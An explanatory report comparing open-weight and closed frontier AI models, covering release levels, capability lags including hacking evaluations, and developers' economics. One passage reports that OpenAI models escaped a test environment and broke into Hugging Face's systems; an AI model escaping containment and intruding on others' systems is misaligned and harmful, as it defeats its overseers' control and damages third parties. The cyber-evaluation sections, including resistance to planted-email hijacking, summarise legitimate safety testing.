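# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: what each contributes to innovation, security and governance

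## What are open-weight and closed models, and how might they complement each other?

A large AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a program that turns an input into an output through a very long chain of arithmetic. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the result. The developer's software sets them during training by running the model on vast numbers of examples, comparing each output with the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, where the model picks up general patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of files that costs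 almost nothing to copy.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to improve its performance in a minority language or to teach it the format of medical notes. It needs far less computing than the original training, so organisations without the resources to build a large model can still adapt one.

People can use a model by sending requests to a copy that someone else runs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another and get answers back. They can also self-host the model, which means running it on computers that they own or rent and control. Self-hosting requires the model's weights. The weights of an open-weight model are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model through a service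 that the developer or a partner runs. The debate is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

### The range of release

Bengio and colleagues count seven levels of access, from least to most open. The first four, all closed, are models that no outsider can use, models available only inside an app, models available through an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API. The other three are models with downloadable weights, models whose developers add the training data and code but restrict their use, and models with everything published and no restrictions.

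Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a current example of closed models, which customers pay to access without ever receiving the weights. For an open-weight example, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral had posted its latest large model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ("Parameters" here roughly means weights.) A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index lists one from December 2025, Olmo 3.1 32B, by the non-profit research institute Ai2.

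Many releases fall between these points. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Nemotron, a family of models for which the chip maker Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data. The OECD treats code, data, weights and licences as separate things that a developer can open or restrict independently, which is why "open source" is usually the wrong name for a downloadable model. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla had no reason to undercount, since it makes open-source software and campaigns for open AI.

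One company can also release both open-weight and closed models. In October 2026 Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. The open-weight model runs on two desktop computers, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

### What control of the weights allows

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls, which gives the developer most of its powers over the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main ones: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and account bans. A developer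 that publishes the weights gives up these powers, and users gain roughly the same control over their own copies.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | The developer can monitor and filter requests, but users must send their data to someone else's computers. | Users can keep their data in-house, but the developer cannot see misuse. |
| Altering the model | Users can make only the changes that the developer permits. | Users can fine-tune it for any purpose, including the removal of safeguards. |
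| Fixing flaws | The developer can correct the model for everyone at once, and users cannot refuse the change. | Users can stay on a version they trust, but a fix reaches only those who install it. |
| Withdrawing it | The developer can switch it off, and users then lose it. | Users can keep it indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall it. |
| Looking inside | Outsiders can test only how it behaves. | Researchers can study its internal workings, and so can attackers. |

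Governments, as well as developers, can force a closed model offline after its release. In the summer of 2026, the White House raised a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and the company disputed its seriousness. Export controls then took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A government that wants to stop a dangerous model would see this as an advantage of closed release, but a withdrawal could disrupt a hospital or bank that relies on the model.

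*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company whose business depends on open-weight models, helped write the paper, which makes this admission more credible. The paper adds that fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes accidentally weakens its refusals.

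In practice, both sets of powers are smaller than the table suggests. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, so mainly well-resourced users can do it. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) points out that, even with published weights, researchers cannot yet analyse a model as fully as they can a conventional program. It also notes that a closed model loses much of its safety advantage if its developer does little monitoring.

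### The claim that the two kinds complement each other

Bateman and colleagues also made an early version of the claim. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had brought the group of eighteen together in April 2024 from AI companies, universities and civil society. They wrote that open and closed models both have "legitimate, positive, and important roles" and will exist side by side. But they thought a small set of models, mostly future ones, might be too dangerous to release openly at first. For these they favoured caution, including staged access, in which vetted users get a model first and the public gets it later or never. They wanted release decisions to depend on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and on the matching marginal benefit.

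By 2026 the claim had become stronger and gained commercial backers. *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, a post by Briski on Nvidia's own blog, quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as telling a conference in March, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open." On 24 July Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both kinds and would lose from a restriction on either.

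The fullest statement comes from the Brookings think tank's *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (10 August 2026), which describes each type of AI as having a "distinct and complementary role". Closed-model providers have a strong incentive to invest in polished, frequently updated products because they control deployment. Open-weight models serve users who need to adapt a finished model but would gain little from its training data. Fully open models serve those who want the most freedom to build something new. This goes further than Carnegie's version. Two products can both be useful and coexist for decades without either making the other more valuable.

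### The open letter of July 2026

Huang's July post promoted an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Officials in Washington were then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories wanted to prevent limits on open models in general. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition would spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On security, they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to widen access to computing, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature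 restrictions".

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Released weights are beyond the developer's control, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories do not suggest a capability level at which a developer should hold a model back, though the Carnegie group had thought this question most needed an answer.

About 25 companies signed at the start. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August, and the number later rose to about 270. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing, and Mistral and Hugging Face built their businesses around open models. All of them gain when more organisations run more models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concludes that, in general, a company's source of revenue helps predict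 its position.

OpenAI does not fit that pattern well. It earns its money mainly from closed models, and two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI still signed the letter over the following weekend. The letter does not oblige signatories to release anything, so OpenAI gave up little by signing.

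Anthropic is not on the list. It too sells access to closed models and would gain if the law restricted open competitors. In a reply on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He accepted the letter's points about access and customer control and, for at least some uses, its point about competition. He disagreed about security, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence could take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the matter case by case.

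### Three meanings of "complement"

People who call the two kinds complementary tend to mean one of three things, and the evidence that would support each is different.

Saying that open-weight and closed models complement each other most often means that they suit different tasks. The Microsoft letter recommends keeping frontier-scale models for problems that need them and giving routine work to cheaper, specialised ones. Briski describes systems that apply several models, some general and some specialised, to one business problem. This division of labour plausibly describes how companies buy AI today. But where it depends on closed models being more capable, it will last only as long as their lead, and the capability lag (the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one) is now measured in months. A division based on privacy or the freedom to modify a model should last longer.

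Open-weight and closed models can also complement each other by each providing something the other uses. Research that needs access to the weights, including some of AISI's safety work, depends on open models, and developers of closed models can read the results. Developers of both kinds also build on the same open-source software, as Bateman and colleagues observe, though that software would exist without open-weight models. In the other direction, developers of open-weight models can train them on the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic objects to this when Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale, so at least some of this exchange happens against the provider's wishes.

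In the last sense, open-weight and closed models complement each other as insurance, because each kind limits the damage when the other fails. The best-known example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work as hacking, so it used an open-weight model from Z.AI instead. Hugging Face has an interest in open models, but this is a good example because both the failure and the remedy were real.

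Closed models offer less protection against problems with open-weight models than the reverse. AISI argues that the capability lag gives defenders who have the best closed models some time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag helps only before an open release. If a widely used open-weight model has a serious flaw, every product built on it may inherit that flaw, and closed models provide no way to recall the copies.

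### The case that they are substitutes

Economists use "complement" more strictly. Two goods are complements, like printers and ink, if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if it lowers that demand. By this test, much of the evidence suggests that open-weight and closed models are not complements.

The telecoms company AT&T has replaced closed models with open ones for some of its work. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models now account for about 25% of AT&T's AI use and that the company expects the share to reach 80%. AT&T cites cost, control of its data and a wider choice of suppliers. It is only one customer, but spending that moves from closed models to open ones is a direct loss to the sellers of closed models.

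*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a good open-weight model gives buyers a credible alternative, so sellers of closed models must price accordingly even if no customers leave. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the API price. Patience makes the same argument about the market in October 2026. This pressure on prices cannot be very strong yet, since Axios found in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models.

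Usage figures do not settle whether open-weight and closed models complement or replace each other. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 50% used both kinds of model, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. The half who use both may be giving each kind the work it does best, or they may be partway through a switch like AT&T's. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to many models. Some new models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took demand from rivals. This suggests the answer varies from release to release, though the data predate the strongest open-weight models now available.

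The two views can both be right about different people. A company that pays less for routine work and keeps a second model in reserve benefits from having both kinds on the market, even if every dollar it saves comes out of a closed developer's revenue. But if the quality of open-weight models depends partly on the outputs of closed ones, someone has to keep paying for the closed models, and the customers who switch to open-weight models were among those paying.

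## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

On general tests in 2026, new open-weight models mostly matched closed models released two to six months earlier. Independent estimates of the lag in hacking ability mostly fall between four and seven months. The length of the lag affects which work buyers give closed models, how much time their developers have to recover costs, and how much time defenders have to prepare.

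### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's capability lag is the number of days between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for major releases since May 2024, using scores from the Progress Index. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in October to put models from different years on one scale.

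The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first closed model to reach that level, so the lag at release was 64 days.

The lag in time is different from the gap in points on a given day. On 3 December, Kimi was 31 points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. A far better closed model released the next day would sharply widen that gap but not the lag, because Kimi would still match Fable 5.1. If nobody released anything, the gap would stay the same and the lag would grow by a day every day. Kimi's lag had already grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. A model's lag is therefore lowest on its release day, and an average over all days is higher.

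Raschka's figures for the lag on release day show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, so an organisation that rules out Chinese models faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

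Comparisons across several years are harder. Writing for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can cover such a long span, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Recent models all score near the top on old tests, which makes open-weight models seem to have caught up, while older models score close to zero on new tests. Indexes that combine many tests reduce this problem, but their results depend on how they link old tests to new ones.

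### General capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. The average gap was about 7 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it estimated an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, since the first average covers almost three years and the second only five months.

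For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times on random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open-weight models, and the average lag rose from four months to six when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher.

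The scores behind that difference have large uncertainties. Epoch put Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6 points, with a range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure by testing one model in depth. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and tested it in mathematics, science, software and hacking. It used a statistical method from exam design that adjusts results for task difficulty. GLM-5.2 scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, putting it six months behind.

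The gap varies widely by subject. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best closed models, scoring 98.6% on one set of competition problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. In software, it was well behind. CAISI found it significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written, although Z.ai had placed its model between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can finish. The evaluation group METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and scores a model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. These estimates imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as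 open-weight models can at any given time (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models double faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But that extrapolates a fitted trend a long way, and neither Epoch's averages nor Raschka's release-day figures show the lag shrinking.

These lags apply to the largest open-weight models. For models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of up to a year, as of August 2025.

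### Hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI published a study comparing the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the most capable open-weight model in this field, with that of earlier closed models.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as website attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 were at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

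GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. This held at all four levels, although only eight tasks tested expert skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack on its own. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability.

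AISI concluded from the two parts that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched:

| Cost at developers' list prices | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
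| Full run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. A cheap run is also poor value if the model stalls early, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did on the network.

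AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. It could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated network had no defenders, and the results apply only to hacking. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

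Like AISI, CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the lower end of AISI's range. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models. It resisted attempts to hijack it through planted emails and documents better than other open-weight models, but less well than US closed models.

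Two weeks later, the British and American institutes jointly tested a stronger model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

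On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes called their results preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. They did not say how many months open models trailed closed ones. Closed models had made their big jump only in April, so a wide performance gap in July did not necessarily mean that open models were many months behind.

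By October Z.ai led among open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of Epoch's index built for hacking, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's own figures suggested a much smaller gap. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. That beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable 5 was then about two months old. One test chosen by the model's developer is weaker evidence than an independent index, but the result matters for misuse even if it somewhat overstates the model's ability.

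### Why the figures differ

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
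| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months, or 6 for US open-weight models |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of rule for measuring the gap, as Epoch's estimates of four and six months show. Another likely cause is inflated scores on public benchmarks. The questions circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune a model for a test they know. Either raises the score without making the model equally better at other work. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that their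 developers may tune harder for public ones. If so, its estimates of the gap are too low.

Two other sets of results fit this explanation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on a public software benchmark, but by 36 points on the software test that CAISI had kept private. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12.

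Neither comparison isolates the effect of leakage, because CAISI's private test also sets a different kind of task and leaves the best models more room to outscore the others, and Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests at the same time. Still, anyone choosing a model for work unlike any public benchmark should probably expect a longer lag than the headline figures.

Long tasks may also widen the gap, though length alone does not reliably do so. Small errors add up over hundreds of actions, and a model must notice and repair them to finish. This would explain why GLM-5.2 trailed by more on AISI's network than on AISI's narrow tasks. But Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag also comes from long tasks, and it is close to Epoch's general average.

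The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the model would have picked up Claude's general knowledge and programming but much less about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is plausible for Kimi K3, but CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose lag was shorter in hacking than overall. Either Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 differently or distillation is not the main cause.

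The effort testers put into each model also affects its scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between most of the models on those tests. Outside hosts can also run an open-weight model slightly incorrectly, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

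The government testers switched off the outer safeguards on US closed models, such as the filters that screen requests, to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers use the models with those filters on. For a security team whose legitimate requests the filters block, the practical gap between open and closed models is smaller than the gap measured in these tests.

### The newest models and the unreleased ones

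Closed developers widened their lead in points during the autumn. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above its predecessor and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. That puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, about 16 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's October score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the same two models lead Epoch's general index. Epoch's four-month average dates from May and includes neither model.

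Which model ranks first depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. The leading closed model therefore differs between fields, and an open-weight model's lag in one field is weak evidence of its lag in another.

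Fable 5.2 does not lengthen the three-month lag that Raschka gives for open-weight models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still matches Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 will affect estimates of the lag once it is clear how long an open-weight model takes to match its score of 368.

All these figures compare released models. A closed developer has a working model for some time before releasing it and may never release its best one. Epoch gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding a model back. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before it released Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trailed Anthropic's internal models by about five months when it came out, rather than two.

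Open-weight developers also hold models back, though the known delays are short. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The published lag is the right measure for a company choosing what to buy, which can only choose from models on sale. A government that wants to know how far the leading laboratories have progressed should treat that lag as a minimum.

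## Who pays for frontier models?

Customers and investors pay for closed frontier models. Customers buy subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT, or pay API fees that rise with the tokens they use. Investors buy shares or lend money because they expect those payments to grow. An open-weight model also costs a lot to train, but anyone can run it without paying the developer. Most companies that publish weights therefore need another way to earn money from users.

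### How closed models fund their successors

A closed developer has to pay for its next model while still selling the current one, and it often reserves computing capacity years in advance. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Nolan (2026) covers the latest quarter in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and investor documents. Dina (2026) collects many of them in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

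| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion | $750 billion through 2030 |
| Latest share sale | $79.4 billion | $20 billion, not yet complete |

Anthropic's revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without a further $2 billion in charges from a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for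 the rise in value of notes that convert into shares.

By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the full prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Customers had therefore covered most of its spending. It sold more shares because it has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments that this total leaves out. The IPO was the largest on record, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), but the amount raised is less than a tenth of these commitments and includes proceeds from shares that existing owners sold.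 The rest has to come from future sales, or from more borrowing and share sales.

OpenAI depends much more on investors. In 2025 it lost $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company will use about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI expects revenue to triple next year, to about $105 billion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) found no growth over the previous two months. Investors have been slow to fill its $20 billion funding round, even after OpenAI cut the target, and borrowing is expensive because the company has no rating from the major credit agencies. It also has $750 billion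 in computing commitments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

Some of this investment is circular. A cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's computers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that this arrangement inflated valuations, because heavy spending on computing earned the investor revenue and also justified a higher share price at the next funding round. Amazon, for example, had put $8 billion into Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, partly on its own assumptions. Grogan concluded in March that the structure was collapsing. Eight months later, public investors bought Anthropic shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, four times that of February. Those investors could be wrong, but by then Anthropic had revenue of $17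 billion a quarter, which is hard to explain by circular investment alone.

### How long a closed model needs to pay for itself

The commitments are fixed, but the revenue depends partly on staying ahead of open-weight models. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the capability lag could matter.

Suppose that a closed model costs $2 billion to develop, and that being better than any open-weight model earns its developer an extra $500 million a month. Call this extra profit the premium. The developer recovers its costs after 2,000 / 500 = 4 months. If an open-weight model then catches up and the premium disappears, the result depends only on the lag:

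| Lag | Premium earned | Profit or loss on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3 billion | $1 billion profit |
| 4 months | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| 3 months | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss |
| 2 months | $1 billion | $1 billion loss |

To break even with a three-month lag, the developer would have to earn a premium of $667 million a month or build the model for $1.5 billion. Most estimates of the lag fall between two and seven months, so on these numbers the model could make or lose money depending on which estimate is right.

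The relevant lag also depends on which models a customer is willing to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, which would be enough time for a closed developer to earn back just over half of the $2 billion. The best US open-weight model was 175 days behind, and if every customer refused to use Chinese models, the developer would earn almost $2.9 billion in that time. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would therefore be worth a lot to closed developers, whether or not it improved security.

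The weakest assumption is that the premium ends on the day an open-weight model catches up. To switch, a company has to test the new model, rewrite its instructions and get approval from its lawyers and security staff. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from a firm that sells data to investors, estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. If half the premium survived after a three-month lag, the developer would earn the missing $500 million in two more months and break even after five.

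The premium can also start shrinking long before anyone catches up. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, point out in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that an open-weight model only has to be good enough for most commercial work. If existing open-weight models cut the premium by a third from the first day, the developer would need six months to recover its costs.

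Anthropic's third quarter is a partial test. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two weeks into the quarter, and it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 on one web programming leaderboard. Customers already had reason to look for cheaper models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The head of another company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Yet Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced that growth by about $600 million, or roughly 3.5% of the quarter's revenue.

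So the premium did not vanish when an open-weight model came close. This is only one quarter, though, and Kimi K3 was still about three months behind on broader tests. Anthropic released a better model on 1 September, and some customers may have had contracts they could not leave yet. Revenue growth also slowed from 144% in the previous quarter, and some of that slowdown could be due to cheaper rivals.

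### Why companies publish weights they could sell

A developer that publishes weights creates competitors for its own service. Any cloud company can host the model and charge only enough to cover its computing, because it did not pay for the training. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million. That is a lot to spend on something others can use for free, but it is far less than the leading US developers spend, partly because of more efficient designs and partly because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of closed models.

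Nvidia's return comes from selling chips to whoever runs the model. "Free AI should be great for chips," Huang said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. The newsletter A Letter a Day cites a $26 billion Nvidia investment in open-weight research and development, and describes the same motive less favorably. It argues that customers have limited budgets, so any profit a closed developer keeps is money that isn't spent on chips.

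Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and rents out cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for computing to train and run AI, which Alibaba can supply. Its cloud revenue grew 34% year over year in the September quarter of 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the AI-related part of that growth to developers who build on Qwen, but demand for AI computing was also rising quickly at other cloud companies.

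Moonshot has no large cloud business and hopes to find customers for the model itself. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said in August 2025 that publishing weights does little to improve a model but helps find people who will build on it, such as a start-up that wants to train a legal assistant. Moonshot also sells access to its models. It offered Kimi K3 as a service eleven days before it planned to publish the weights, which gave it a short period without competing hosts. Yang had been sceptical of open release in March 2024, when he said it would "very likely be irrational" for a company with the leading model and that laggards were the ones likely to do it.

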